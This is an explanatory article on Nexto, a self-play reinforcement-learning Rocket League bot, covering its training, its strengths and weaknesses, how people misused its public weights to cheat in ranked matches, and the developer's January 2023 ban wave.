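# Nexto: the Rocket League bot that became an online cheat

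## What was Nexto, and how was it trained?

Nexto is a computer program that plays *Rocket League*, a video game in which players use cars to play football. A group of volunteers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and released it in 2022 as a practice opponent for offline matches. What it learned is stored in a file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who has the file can copy and run it. From late 2022, other people used the public model to play ranked online matches in their place, and in January 2023 the game's developer, Psyonix, banned the accounts it had found doing this.

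### The game and its ranks

Psyonix, a studio that Epic Games owns, released Rocket League in 2015. Two teams of one, two or three cars drive around a walled arena and try to push an oversized ball into the other side's goal. A match lasts five minutes, with overtime if the scores are level. Cars can jump, flip in mid-air and drive up the walls. They can also burn boost, a fuel that speeds them up on the ground and lets them fly. Cars collect boost from 34 pads on the arena floor. Six of these fill the tank, and the other 28 add 12 per cent each.

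Rocket League's physics takes a long time to learn. The ball reacts differently depending on the shape of the car and which part of it touches the ball, which is why Gizmodo ranks dribbling, or carrying the ball on the car's roof, among the hardest skills in the game. A good dribbler finishes with a flick, which means jumping and flipping the car to throw the ball at the goal, and Nexto became known for this move.

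Most serious play happens online in ranked matches. Winning raises a player's matchmaking rating (MMR) and losing lowers it. This rating determines the player's rank. The ranks, from lowest to highest, are Bronze, Silver, Gold, Platinum, Diamond, Champion, Grand Champion and Supersonic Legend (SSL).

### RLBot and RLGym

People were writing bots for Rocket League before anyone trained one to a high level. They gathered around RLBot, a community framework for running custom bots. Its stated purpose is to help people create bots for the game's offline modes, "just for fun". The framework passes values such as the positions of the car and the ball to the bot's program, and sends the program's button presses back to the game. Authors can choose how the program decides what to press, but traditionally they wrote rules by hand, such as "if the ball is here and moving there, drive to this point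 and jump". Enthusiasts played against the bots or entered them in tournaments against other bots. Psyonix supported the hobby, and in 2020 it released an interface that helped outside developers build bots.

RLGym, made by a separate group, is an open-source library that turns Rocket League into a training environment for reinforcement learning. *The Rocket League Gym*, the page for an early version of the library, compares it to OpenAI's Gym, a widely used standard for such environments. Under that standard, the learning program receives an observation of the game, returns an action, and then receives a new observation and a numerical reward. The early version worked through a plugin for BakkesMod, a modding tool for the PC game, and offered ready-made environments for one-on-one, two-on-two and three-on-three matches. Bot developers could set the game's speed, supply a reward function,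 and have the bot play against itself.

RLGym is for bots that learn, whereas scripted bots belong to RLBot. Press coverage of the later cheating sometimes confused the two projects, implying that most bots made with RLGym were scripted. PC Gamer's *Uh oh, people are now using AI to cheat in Rocket League* explains that an RLGym bot's author tells the system which outcomes are desirable, and the behaviour emerges over many hours of simulated play. RLGym's group built Nexto and then let RLBot offer it to players, according to MMOBomb's *Not Only Can Players Beat Me In Rocket League*.

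### From Necto to Nexto

Nexto was the second bot in a series. The first, Necto, reached about Diamond rank and became the 2022 champion among RLBot's bots. *ML/RL in Rocket League*, a post on Oregon State University's blog site written while Nexto was still in training, describes playing against Necto. The blogger had lost every duel but noticed that Necto mostly ignored the walls and the air, and had heard that its learning had stagnated. On the project's code page, *Necto*, Rolv-Arild puts Nexto several ranks higher than Necto, at roughly the first division of Grand Champion. The stated goal was a version that could beat professionals.

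RLGym was available by March 2021, about a year earlier than Wired reported. The release list in piwheels' *rlgym*, an archive page for the software package, begins with version 0.1.0 on 6 March 2021 and reaches version 1.0.0 on 27 August of that year. Wired's article of January 2023, which Slashdot's *Cheaters Hacked an AI Bot and Beat the Rocket League Elite* reproduces at length, says enthusiasts announced RLGym "last April", meaning April 2022. But a version of Necto, which was trained with RLGym, is dated 25 March 2022. The evidence suggests that Nexto itself dates from the first half of 2022. A set of match replays that yuyuあいうえお (2022), in *RLbot*, uploaded that June includes games against an opponent named Nexto from the 16th of the month.

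### The training loop

Nexto started with no knowledge of the game and no human matches to imitate. Its training repeated one cycle over and over:

1. Many games run at once, far above normal speed and spread over several computers. The current version of the network drives the cars. It makes a decision, holds the same controls for eight ticks of the game's physics, and decides again. The physics runs at 120 ticks a second, so this comes to 15 decisions per second of game time.
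2. Each computer records what the network observed, what it did and what reward followed, and sends the record to a central learner.
3. The learner adjusts the network so that actions which led to high reward become more likely and actions which led to low reward become less likely.
4. The computers fetch the adjusted network and start new games with it.

In these games the bot plays against copies of itself, a method called self-play. This is useful because the opponent is always about as good as the bot, so the games get harder as it improves. In some games the newest version plays saved older ones, which penalises it if it has learned to beat its current self but forgotten how to handle an earlier style.

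Training against people would have been much slower. Rolv-Arild estimates that it would have taken hundreds of people playing at once to produce data as fast as accelerated self-play, ideally with players about as skilled as the bot at every stage.

The third step uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The network is the policy, which is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward usually follows from that situation. If an action brings more reward than the critic predicted, its advantage, written A, is positive and PPO raises the action's probability; if it brings less, A is negative and PPO lowers the probability.

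The difficulty lies in how far to move. A batch of games is a noisy sample, and a big change in response to it can wreck a policy that was working. PPO therefore takes the ratio r between the action's new probability and its old one, and maximises the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" means that values of r outside the range count as the nearest end of it. Suppose ε is 0.2, a common setting, and the old policy chose a successful action 10 per cent of the time. Raising that to 12 per cent improves the score, but going beyond 12 per cent earns nothing more. The new policy has no incentive to stray far from the old one, which is the sense of "proximal".

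### What the network receives

Nexto receives exact numbers from the game instead of looking at the screen, which gives it an advantage over human players before any learning begins. The program describes every object in the arena with a row of 24 numbers. They record what the object is (the bot's own car, a teammate, an opponent, the ball or a boost pad), where it is, how it moves and spins, which way it points, how much boost it has or gives, and a few details such as whether a car can still flip. For an orange car, the program rotates the coordinates so that the network always plays in the same direction.

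A duel has 37 such rows: two cars, the ball and 34 pads. A three-a-side match has 41. An ordinary network expects an input of fixed length, and its makers would have had to train one for each team size or fill the gaps with dummy values. Nexto uses attention instead, the mechanism that also underlies large language models. From the row for its own car, together with its previous action, the network computes a list of numbers called a query, q. From every row i it computes two more lists, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The fit between the query and each key sets a weight,

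wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

The network passes on the weighted sum of the values. The weights add up to one however many rows there are, and the sum has the same length for two cars as for six. Training can teach the network to give a nearby opponent a large weight and a distant boost pad almost none. In *Ripple*, a write-up of a later bot by the same developer, Rolv gives this flexibility as a reason for using a similar design again.

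Both Necto and Nexto measure positions from their own car, but Nexto also rotates everything to match the car's heading. This probably helped, because a ball straight ahead produces the same numbers whether the car faces north or east, so the network doesn't have to learn the same manoeuvre separately for each direction. Nexto's network also has more parameters than Necto's.

### Ninety actions

A Rocket League car has eight controls. Five are continuous: throttle, steer, pitch (nose up or down), yaw (nose left or right) and roll, the last three of which rotate the car in the air. The other three, jump, boost and handbrake, are on or off. Continuous controls allow infinitely many actions, but some professionals reach the top level using a keyboard, which limits each of the five to three settings (−1, 0 and 1). With those settings, there are 3⁵ × 2³ = 1,944 possible combinations.

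Most of these are redundant or useless. Steering matters on the ground and yaw in the air, so one setting can serve for both, and there is no point in boosting while reversing. Rolv reports that such economies bring the total down to 90. Nexto's own code uses this reduced set, and the count is easy to reproduce:

| Situation | Choices | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, no boost | 3 throttle × 3 steer × 2 handbrake | 18 |
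| Ground, with boost (throttle forward) | 3 steer × 2 handbrake | 6 |
| Air, no jump | (27 rotations − 3 already covered by ground actions) × 2 boost | 48 |
| Jump or flip (no yaw) | 3 pitch × 3 roll × 2 boost | 18 |
| Total | | 90 |

The network gives each of the 90 actions a score. During training, it picks actions at random, with probabilities set by the scores, so it keeps trying alternatives. In a real match, it can take the action with the highest score.

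Necto instead chose throttle, steer, jump, boost and handbrake separately, which allows 3² × 2³ = 72 combinations. In the air, pitch copied the throttle, and steering became yaw, or roll if the handbrake was on. Nexto has slightly more options, even though its list leaves out the pointless ones. The advantage is that Nexto can pitch, yaw and roll independently in the air. Because it picks a whole action at once, it can also favour a combination of two controls without favouring either one alone.

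### Rewards

Nexto's makers shaped its behavior most through the reward function. Rewarding only goals hardly works for an untrained network, which presses buttons more or less at random, almost never scores, and so gets almost nothing to learn from. Bots that start from scratch need, in Rolv's words, "a lot of hand-holding to even start approaching the ball". The usual solution is reward shaping, which means adding smaller rewards for progress toward scoring.

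RLGym's beginner's guide, *Training an Agent*, gives a simple example in which a goal earns a reward of 10. At each decision, the bot can also earn up to 0.1 for the speed of the ball towards the opponent's goal, up to 0.01 for its own speed towards the ball, and 0.002 for being in the air. A car driving at the ball at top speed collects 0.15 a second, so it would need about 67 seconds to match the reward for one goal. Nexto's values were different, but the example shows how a designer has to balance small, frequent rewards against the reward for scoring.

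They also show a trap. The third reward pays for movement towards the ball and charges nothing for movement away from it. A car could approach, back off and approach again, and get paid each time. The low weight limits the damage in this case. A more principled remedy is to define a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising the situation s is, and to pay only for changes in it:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

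Here s′ is the situation after the action, and γ is the discount factor, a number just below one that makes later rewards count for less. If γ = 0.99 and Φ rises as the ball gets closer to the opponent's goal, a shot that lifts Φ from 0.40 to 0.50 gives the bot a reward of 0.99 × 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.095. If the ball then rolls back to where it was, the bot gets 0.99 × 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.104. With the second reward discounted by 0.99, the two add up to about −0.008, so the bot gains nothing by knocking the ball back and forth.

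The same cancellation holds over any number of steps, so after T steps the shaping rewards add up to γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start). As T grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, leaving −Φ(start), which the bot's behaviour cannot change. The best policy is therefore the same with or without shaping, but shaping gives the bot useful feedback much earlier.

The makers of Necto and Nexto combined several such signals and changed their weights between the two versions. *AI Cheat Bedevils Popular Esport*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists three inputs to Nexto's reward function: the car's velocity, its distance from the ball, and where it touched the ball in a pass or shot. Getting the mixture right was slow work. Aech, who co-wrote RLGym, called engineering reward functions "an art all to itself" and told players that Nexto had been "exceptionally hard to make". This difficulty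 suggested that few people would soon produce a rival, although Aech expected someone to train a better bot with RLGym eventually.

### The scale of the training

According to *AI Cheat Bedevils Popular Esport*, Nexto played about 250,000 hours of Rocket League against itself. That would take about 28.5 years of nonstop play at normal speed. At 15 decisions a second, each car made about 13.5 billion decisions over those games.

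The calendar time was far shorter because the games ran fast and in parallel. *ML/RL in Rocket League* gives the only published rate, which is for Necto, as 18 hours of game time every five minutes, or 216 times real time. At that rate, 250,000 hours would take about 48 days, though Nexto's larger network and different computers could have made its training faster or slower. The rate also helps explain Rolv-Arild's remark about human opponents, because matching it in duels would take 216 people playing around the clock.

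## How good was Nexto, and where was it weak?

Nexto's makers estimate that it plays at about Grand Champion I, the lowest of the three Grand Champion ranks and well below professional level. Rolv-Arild gives this estimate for every team size and says it corresponds to the top 0.12 per cent of players in 1v1, 0.95 per cent in 2v2 and 0.46 per cent in 3v3.

### One rank, three percentages

The three percentages were more likely converted from a single estimate than measured separately, so the gaps between them may not mean that Nexto was much better in duels than in teams. All three match the share of players at Grand Champion I or above in Season 8 of the ranked game, as listed in Esports Tales' *Rocket League Rank Distribution in Season 16 and percentage of players*, which collects the figures Psyonix publishes after each season.

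| Share of players at or above this rank, Season 8 | 1v1 | 2v2 | 3v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond I | 8.81% | 41.91% | 21.33% |
| Champion I | 1.13% | 12.17% | 5.47% |
| Grand Champion I | 0.12% | 0.95% | 0.46% |
| Grand Champion II | 0.06% | 0.22% | 0.14% |
| Grand Champion III | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Supersonic Legend | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Rocket League ranks players separately in each mode, and according to Dot Esports, they have to win ten placement matches in a mode to get a rank there. When Psyonix (2016) recalibrated the ranks, it said that the skill curve for 1v1 looks different from the one for 3v3, and it set separate criteria for each mode. It wanted similar percentages of players to reach Champion and above in every mode, but by Season 8 the percentage was more than ten times as high in 2v2 as in 1v1. Grand Champion I was about eight times as exclusive in 1v1 as in 2v2,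 for bots as well as people. The percentages therefore can't show which mode suited Nexto best.

They also change over time. In Psyonix's breakdown of 2v2 for Season 22, in 2026, 1.16 per cent of players are Grand Champions and 0.04 per cent are Supersonic Legends, so the same rank would now put Nexto in the top 1.2 per cent.

Nexto was much better than Necto on all of these scales. In Season 8, about 42 per cent of 2v2 players were at Diamond I, roughly Necto's level, or higher. A regular player could expect to beat Necto with practice, but most would never reach Nexto's rank.

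### How far it was from the professionals

Three ranks lie above Grand Champion I: Grand Champion II, Grand Champion III and Supersonic Legend. Each Grand Champion rank has four divisions, according to Epic Games' *What are Rocket League Competitive Ranks?*, so a player entering Grand Champion I must climb twelve divisions to reach the top rank. In Season 8, half of the 1v1 players at or above Nexto's estimated rank were above it.

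Supersonic Legend has a minimum rating but no maximum, and Dot Esports describes a vast disparity between its weakest members and the best players in the game. By their own estimate, Nexto's makers fell short of their goal of beating professionals. They cancelled its successor, Tecko, because it stopped improving. They also made an upgraded version, Nexto+, but kept it private, so the Grand Champion estimate applies only to the bot the public could download.

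Much of the press coverage in January 2023 suggested that Nexto was stronger than this. Kotaku called it "God-tier", and Wired's headline said cheaters were beating the Rocket League elite. Gizmodo reported that even top-tier players were having trouble. Esports.net went furthest, calling the bot "a perfect performer that will win in almost every scenario".

That was close to the truth for an average player, who was ranked Gold III in 1v1 and 3v3. But it can't be true of a bot whose proper rank is Grand Champion I. A rating stops rising when wins and losses balance, so such a bot would win about half its matches against players at its rank and fewer against higher-ranked players.

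Rolv-Arild gives no match record to support the estimate, but there is some evidence from outside the project. In a video by the YouTuber SunlessKhan, an account suspected of using Nexto climbed from Diamond to Grand Champion in one day. This is plausible. A player typically has to win two or three matches in a row to move up a division. Even from the bottom of Diamond I, Grand Champion I is 24 divisions away, so the climb would take 48 to 72 straight wins, or four to six hours on the match clock. A bot that beat almost everyone below Grand Champion could play that many matches in a day without tiring.

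The climb is good evidence that the account's driver was at least near Grand Champion level. It is weaker evidence of how good Nexto was, because people could mistake a skilled human for the bot, as SunlessKhan showed by imitating Nexto in ranked matches.

Reed Wilen, a professional who plays as "Chicago", described to Wired a match against a suspected bot. In Gizmodo's summary, the opponent moved erratically around the field, but once it had the ball, it carried it perfectly on the hood of its car. As a professional, Wilen can recognize good dribbling. His account fits a player with one outstanding skill and ordinary or poor judgement elsewhere, which a single rank can't convey. It doesn't establish that Nexto was as good as Wilen, since a professional can find an opponent confusing and still be the better player.

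### Why it played the way it did

Nexto's best-known strength, dribbling, depends on making small corrections quickly. The ball starts to roll off the car's roof whenever the car's speed or direction stops matching the ball's, and the driver has to steer back underneath it. Nexto makes 15 decisions a second, so it can start correcting within 67 milliseconds. Rolv, who gave the later bot Ripple an artificial delay, puts a typical human reaction time at about 200 milliseconds. If the ball begins to slide sideways at one metre per second, it moves at most 7 centimetres before Nexto can respond, and about 20 before a person can.

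Nexto also benefits from exact game data. Human players have imperfect depth perception and can't see what is behind the ball, whereas Nexto can track an opponent there. Rolv attributes Nexto's "crazy flick power and accuracy" partly to how quickly it can correct the ball's position. He says people often complained about the unnatural style and reactions of the best bots.

The same advantages made some normal defensive tactics ineffective. A human defender can challenge a dribbler by driving straight at the ball, or fake a challenge and turn away at the last moment, hoping the dribbler will flick too early. A fake works because a human dribbler has to commit before knowing what the defender will do, but Nexto could wait longer and still respond in time.

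When defending, Nexto tended to sit in the goal and wait for the opponent to flick the ball. Rolv says it learned this in self-play because it worked against copies of itself. The copies reacted as fast as Nexto did, so a defender who charged at one risked being dribbled past. A defender who stayed in goal could see the direction of the flick and still get to the ball. This is usually a bad plan for humans, who react too slowly to reach the ball once they have seen where it is going.

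Nexto probably lacked aerial play because it spent little time in the air during training. Rolv describes gravity as a large obstacle for learning bots, because a bot falls unless its training is very specific about keeping it in the air, and the rest of the practice game then takes place on the ground. A bot that spends most of its time on the ground has few chances to discover that a difficult aerial shot is worth attempting. Reaction time is a less likely explanation, since fast corrections should help in the air as well, and Nexto's controls allowed it to rotate freely in flight.

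Experienced players could recognise Nexto by its dribbling on the ground. PC Gamer's reporter, who had played for seven years, watched a clip of a suspected bot in a 2v2 match and had never seen a human play like that at any rank. Skilled human dribblers usually add some aerial manoeuvres, but this car stayed on the ground and carried and flicked the ball almost flawlessly. Gizmodo listed shots that AI could not yet make, including a spinning aerial shot from midfield and a "pinch", in which a player squeezes the ball against a surface to send it away at high speed.

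### Kickoffs and exploits

Nexto was also poor at kickoffs. At the start of a match and after each goal, the ball sits still in the centre and the cars race to it from fixed starting positions. Aech, the RLGym co-author, told players that in several machine-learning projects, bots had become very good at kickoffs early in training, then almost always seemed to lose the skill as the rest of their game improved.

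Aech called the pattern only "fairly curious", but self-play may explain it. A beginner bot can barely hit a moving ball, but the ball is stationary at kickoff, so a good kickoff is one of its few reliable ways to gain an advantage. As the bot improves, kickoffs become a small part of what it has to learn. The same network handles every situation, so a change that improves its dribbling can make its kickoffs worse. Its opponent is a copy with the same fault, so the fault puts neither side at much of a disadvantage.

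Human opponents could exploit Nexto's weakness at kickoffs regularly, because every match begins with one and another follows each goal, whereas a player can't force the bot into an aerial duel. A player who won the first touch could try to score before Nexto got the ball under control.

Players noticed a second habit, which they treated mostly as a joke. Nexto appeared to follow Rule 1, an informal Rocket League rule that two cars that meet bumper to bumper must keep pushing until something else separates them. In a 2v2 match, a player could in principle use this to hold the bot in place, but both would then be out of play, leaving the other two players to compete one-on-one.

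None of this gave players a dependable way to win. In the question-and-answer session that Kotaku quotes, an RLGym author said many people were now looking for behaviours to exploit and hoped somebody would soon find an easy method that worked consistently. Aech confirmed that Nexto did not learn outside its training environment. Unlike a human opponent, the public Nexto would repeat its mistakes in every match, so any exploit would keep working against every copy until somebody retrained the bot.

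### Did Lucy-SKG beat it?

A 2023 research result seems to contradict the makers' estimate. The developers of Lucy-SKG, another Rocket League bot trained by reinforcement learning, reported that it outperformed both Necto and Nexto by a notable margin and called it state of the art. In two-against-two matches decided by the first goal, Lucy-SKG won 300 matches against Nexto and lost 4.

Necto beat Nexto by the same score. This strongly suggests that the tested Nexto was not the bot people could download, since the makers rank the released Nexto several levels above Necto. The developers had trained every model for 1 billion steps, or decisions. The public Nexto had trained for about 13.5 billion decisions per car, so the version that lost 300–4 had at most about 7 per cent of its experience.

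The experiment compares sample efficiency, meaning how much a bot learns from a given amount of play. This is worth studying because simulated matches take time and money, and Lucy-SKG clearly learned faster than Nexto's design over the first billion steps. But a design that learns slowly at first can still end up stronger, and Nexto's larger network and different set of actions may have needed more practice before they helped.

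The match format may have widened the gap. When the first goal wins, each match has only one kickoff, and a side that handles it well can score soon after. If bots are at their best on kickoffs early in training, as Aech observed, testing bots at that stage under this rule gives more weight to a skill that matters less in a full five-minute match.

The Lucy-SKG paper also says that models of this kind did not yet challenge human players. That is true of bots trained for a billion steps, but not of the released Nexto, which was better than about 99% of 2v2 players. To find out whether Lucy-SKG's design could produce a stronger bot, someone would have to train it for as long as Nexto and then play the two finished bots against each other.

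### Superhuman in some situations

A rank is an average over everything that happens in a match. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 per cent of the important moments against a certain opponent are ground dribbles, of which Nexto wins 80 per cent, and that it wins 35 per cent of the rest. Its overall share is

0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.35 = 0.485

so the two are almost equal, even though Nexto is far better at dribbling. If the opponent learns to keep the ball in the air and reduces the dribbles to 10 per cent, Nexto's share falls to 0.395 without any change in its skills.

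This helps explain why people described Nexto with such alarm despite its rank. Weaker players could not keep the ball away from it, so they mostly saw what it did best. Stronger players had more control over where the match was played and could exploit its weaknesses more often. Nexto's reaction time and knowledge of the field could reasonably be called superhuman, and probably its close control of the ball too, but many humans were better at the game as a whole.

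In *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders*, Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026) described Nexto as the most skilled Rocket League bot available to the public, but noted that matches played in one bot's style contain a limited range of behaviour. They had used Nexto to generate data, recording 10,000 hours of 2v2 matches with bots driving all four cars, to train a model that generates video of the game in response to players' controls.

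## How did Nexto get into ranked matches, and what was done about it?

Nexto got into ranked matches because somebody wrote separate software to run it online. Nexto's makers had published the model weights for use with RLBot, which blocks online play, but the new software had no such block. Psyonix responded with a wave of bans on 19 January 2023.

### Why players thought the game was safe

Many players had thought Rocket League's physics made it cheat-proof, according to Forbes' *Psyonix Breaks Silence On 'Rocket League' AI Bots With Sweeping Ban* (2023). *Rocket League AI Bot Deployed By Cheaters In Ranked* quotes a 2019 post in which a player who later became an esports coach called it "one of the only games in the world where there are no cheaters".

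They were confident because Psyonix's servers, rather than the players' machines, decide what happens in a match. Each machine sends the server the controls its player is pressing, and the server works out how the cars and the ball move and sends back the result. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *The Making Of Rocket League*, Psyonix's lead gameplay programmer, Jared Cone, explains that if players had to wait for the server's reply before seeing their own car move, a delay of 40 milliseconds would be uncomfortable, and one above 70 would make playing "pretty much pointless". The player's machine therefore predicts the movement and shows it at once. When the prediction is wrong, the game returns to a slightly earlier state and simulates up to half a second again to catch up.

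A cheater could tamper with the prediction, but only the cheater's own screen would be wrong. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) describes a small test of the same principle. A researcher named Lehtonen wrote a number-guessing game in which each player's machine calculated the result and reported it to the server. A cheater could win by changing a single message. When Lehtonen moved this calculation to the server, the same trick had no effect.

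Psyonix's founder, Dave Hagewood, defended this design soon after the game's release in 2015, when a player called Vlads was winning matches with a car that seemed to teleport. A Reddit user asked whether Vlads was sending the server false coordinates. GamesBeat's *Rocket League has a cheating problem* reports that Hagewood replied that the server sets the coordinates and that the exploit was "quite a bit sneakier than this". He expected his team to find and fix such bugs. Cheaters would then have only the information on their own machines, which he seriously doubted would help anyone beat a significantly better player.

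He had two good reasons. A program that shows enemies through walls gives a large advantage in a shooter, but a Rocket League arena is open, so players can learn almost everything by looking around. Shooters are also easier to automate. An aimbot, which aims a player's gun automatically, mainly needs the direction of the target, whereas a Rocket League program has to work out how to drive, jump and hit a moving ball. Hagewood compared this to the physics problems engineers faced in the DARPA challenge, a robotics competition.

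### Why a bot gets through

Hagewood was right about the physics, and Nexto didn't interfere with it. Each of Nexto's 90 actions is a combination of controls that a person could press on a keyboard. The server receives these controls and calculates the result as it would for any other player, even when Nexto carries the ball across the arena and flicks it into the goal.

Psyonix also could not have stopped the bot by withholding information from it. Some games' servers send each player's machine only what it needs to draw the scene, which stops cheaters from uncovering hidden opponents. But Nexto mostly relies on the movements of the cars and the ball, which a player's machine also needs to draw the arena and make its predictions.

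Hagewood's argument left out the possibility that someone would automate the driving. A weak player can do little with exact positions, but Nexto could act on them, so anyone ranked below Grand Champion who used it could expect to beat significantly better players.

Hagewood also hoped to use statistics to catch a player who "just did something impossible". This would detect a teleporting car, but every move Nexto makes is possible. Nexto is recognizable by its consistency. Forbes describes a 28-second clip in which one suspected bot makes five perfect catches and flicks. A good human player could do any one of them, so a detector has to judge how likely it is that a person would play this way throughout a match.

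Such detectors exist for other games. Alangari and Alharbi list bots, altered game code and overlays that reveal hidden information as separate kinds of cheat, and describe several attempts to recognise cheats from behaviour. A detector for *Mario Kart Wii* scored 0.77 on single frames and 0.91 on whole races, where 1 means catching every cheat without accusing anyone else. In earlier work on shooters similar to *Quake*, detectors were more than 95 per cent accurate when given at least 200 seconds of a character's movement. A Rocket League match lasts longer than that, but a bot that learned by trial and error may be harder to tell from a person than one that follows a rigid script.

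### The bot itself was not hacked

Several reports gave the impression that cheaters had broken into Nexto or altered it. Wired's headline, which Slashdot reproduces, called Nexto a hacked bot. Gizmodo's *Machine Learning AI Has Beat Chess* described AI that people had "hacked into games". *AI Cheat Bedevils Popular Esport* reported that someone had customised the bot to get around its restriction.

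In a question-and-answer session that RLGym's developers held on Reddit, one of them wrote that a person had made their own tools for using a bot online and "just took Nexto from the public repository". Aech told players that these tools lacked the restrictions on online play that RLGym and RLBot have.

Those restrictions were not part of Nexto's weights. Bot Wheels' *Use of Bots in Online Gaming (Rocket League)*, a bot-building team's summary of RLBot's rules, says that the framework disables online play while it is running and that trying to get around this may lead to a ban. The weights only turn a description of the match into scores for the 90 actions. That calculation is the same online and offline, so the cheaters had no restriction to remove from the model itself.

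The makers could do little to fix this. A stricter version of RLBot would not have affected software that didn't use it, and a new version of Nexto would not have changed the copies people already had.

Cheaters also needed no expertise to use the tools, and they didn't have to touch the controller. Kotaku quotes a widely upvoted Reddit post that called the tools "scary easy to install and use" and warned that the problem could get out of control within weeks.

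### From the first bots to the ban wave

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2022 | The first bots appear in online matches, by Psyonix's account. |
| Early January 2023 | Players post videos of suspected bots, and RLGym's developers answer questions on Reddit. |
| 10 January | A Grand Champion player reports meeting Nexto twice in one day. |
| About 11 January | Psyonix tells PC Gamer that it is aware of "a small number of players" using the bot in ranked play. |
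| 13 January | A player posts a clip of what appears to be Nexto combined with another cheat. |
| 19 January | Psyonix bans accounts and publishes a statement. |

The Reddit session probably took place between 1 and 8 January. PC Gamer placed it in the week before its own report, which *Rocket League Is Starting To See Players Use AI To Cheat* (Johnson, 2023) summarised on 11 January. The date of Psyonix's comment is less certain, because PC Gamer added the comment to its report after publication.

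The player who met Nexto twice was a streamer called MrCupid. In a post that Kotaku Australia reproduces, he gave his rank as the third division of Grand Champion I. Nexto's makers estimated that accounts running it would settle at about that rank, so players there would meet it more often than most.

Alongside the clip from 13 January, a player complained that somebody could now switch between Nexto and "demo hacks", apparently a cheat for demolishing opponents' cars. If the player was right, people were adding to the tools within weeks of the first public complaints.

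The ban wave came on Thursday, 19 January. Gizmodo added the news to its article at 12:55 p.m. Eastern time that day, and ComicBook.com's *Rocket League Banwave Cracks Down on Bots* confirms that the bans and the statement came on the same day.

### How many accounts, and how many mistakes?

Psyonix didn't publish the number of accounts involved. It first mentioned "a small number of players", then reported banning "a number of accounts". *Lucy-SKG* (Moschopoulos, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2023) describes the public Nexto as "widely used within ranked games" but gives no figure either.

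Both descriptions could be true, because a few bots can spoil many matches. If a match takes seven minutes, including the wait for the next one, an account playing around the clock gets through about 205 matches a day. A 2v2 match has three other players, so ten such accounts would produce more than 6,000 encounters a day, although some people would meet a bot more than once. One of the three is the bot's teammate, who may gain unearned rating from its play. The player who posted the clip in PC Gamer's report was on the suspected bot's team.

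Complaints are also a poor guide to the total because SunlessKhan's imitation suggests that some players blamed Nexto after losing to a talented human.

The same difficulty applies to the bans, because Psyonix didn't explain how it had identified the accounts and didn't mention errors or appeals in its statement. This matters because bots were probably rare, in which case even a good detector can flag more innocent people than bots. Suppose one account in 1,000 uses a bot, and a detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of people and 95 per cent of bots. Among 100,000 accounts, it would catch 95 of the 100 bots but also flag 4,995 people.

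Checking several matches helps a lot. If the detector had to flag an account in three separate matches, and its mistakes were unrelated, it would catch about 86 bots and wrongly accuse about 12 people. But the mistakes would be related, since somebody who dribbles like Nexto in one match probably does so in the next. Psyonix may have had better evidence than driving style, such as signs of the tools themselves. Its error rate could then have been very low, but outsiders can't tell without knowing its method.

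Psyonix said the ban wave should cover "the vast majority" of accounts that had used bots since late 2022. The studio could compare its bans only with the bots it knew of or suspected, so its estimate would leave out any accounts it had missed.

It is also unclear who made the tools. RLGym's developers referred only to "a person", and *Rocket League AI Bot Deployed By Cheaters In Ranked* reported that nobody knew who had put the bot online, or when.

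### The makers' position

RLGym's developers had known that people could use their work to cheat. They told players that they had not intended the cheating and did not condone it. Aech told PC Gamer that the group was "taking steps to ensure our bots can't be abused in the future".

Aech also argued that Nexto was "not easily replicable". Aech said that building a bot this good takes an intimate knowledge of distributed computing and reinforcement learning, a sense of why good Rocket League players are good, and the ability to predict how a change in the training environment will change the bot. But cheaters could misuse Nexto without replicating its training, because they only had to copy a file.

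The developers said Psyonix had told them "not to publicly release any more bots of this caliber" until it had the situation under control. Psyonix's public statement doesn't mention this instruction. The request made sense, because a stronger bot would have worked with the same kind of tools and carried cheating accounts to higher ranks. But it applied only to future releases, and Nexto was already public.

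The group was becoming more cautious. Rolv told Wired that more advanced versions existed but hadn't been released. *AI Cheat Bedevils Popular Esport* reported that the developers planned to keep their next bot, which would learn from human play, within their core group. Withholding the bot's weights was a more dependable safeguard than adding another restriction to the software, because cheaters can't run the bot without them.

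### Psyonix's statement and its silence

Devin Connors, a community manager at Psyonix, posted the studio's statement on Reddit as Psyonix_Devin. He announced the bans and said Psyonix would keep looking for bots and punishing the players who used them. The studio had restored "Cheating" as a reason players could choose when reporting someone, and its engineers were working on further anti-cheat measures, which he did not describe.

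In its statement, Psyonix declared "zero tolerance" for bots in online play, which it treated as both cheating and matchmaking abuse. The game uses ratings to arrange fair matches, so a rating should reflect a player's own skill. Even if nobody notices Nexto raising an account's rating, the owner can later take over the controls and face opponents who are far too strong, alongside teammates who expected a better partner. Psyonix did not promise in the statement to return any rating that players had lost to bots.

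Connors invited anyone who wanted to work with Psyonix on bots to get in touch, and he did not condemn bot-making itself. This was consistent with the studio's earlier support for it as an offline hobby.

Many players were angry that this had taken so long. Kotaku quoted one who asked why the developers had been silent and whether cheating was "just the future of the game". Forbes reported that the silence had lasted for months while professionals and other players described their encounters. Psyonix had not addressed the players directly, but it had commented briefly to the press. It told PC Gamer that it was "actively investigating solutions", then told Kotaku that it had nothing more to share and that players should report suspected cheaters.

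Connors said Psyonix had been investigating since the bots first appeared. He said the studio preferred not to comment on security and competitive integrity until it was ready to act. When a frustrated player on Twitter wished the studio had spoken earlier, Connors replied, "Do you really believe we weren't aware of what was going on?"

Psyonix had reason to keep its detection method and the date of the bans secret. Cheaters who learn that bans are coming can stop using the bot or change how it behaves before the studio has identified them. Banning many accounts together also makes it harder for cheaters to work out how they were caught. But Psyonix could still have told players that it knew about the problem, especially as it had already told PC Gamer. A short post in early January would have revealed little to cheaters and let players know that their reports were worth making.

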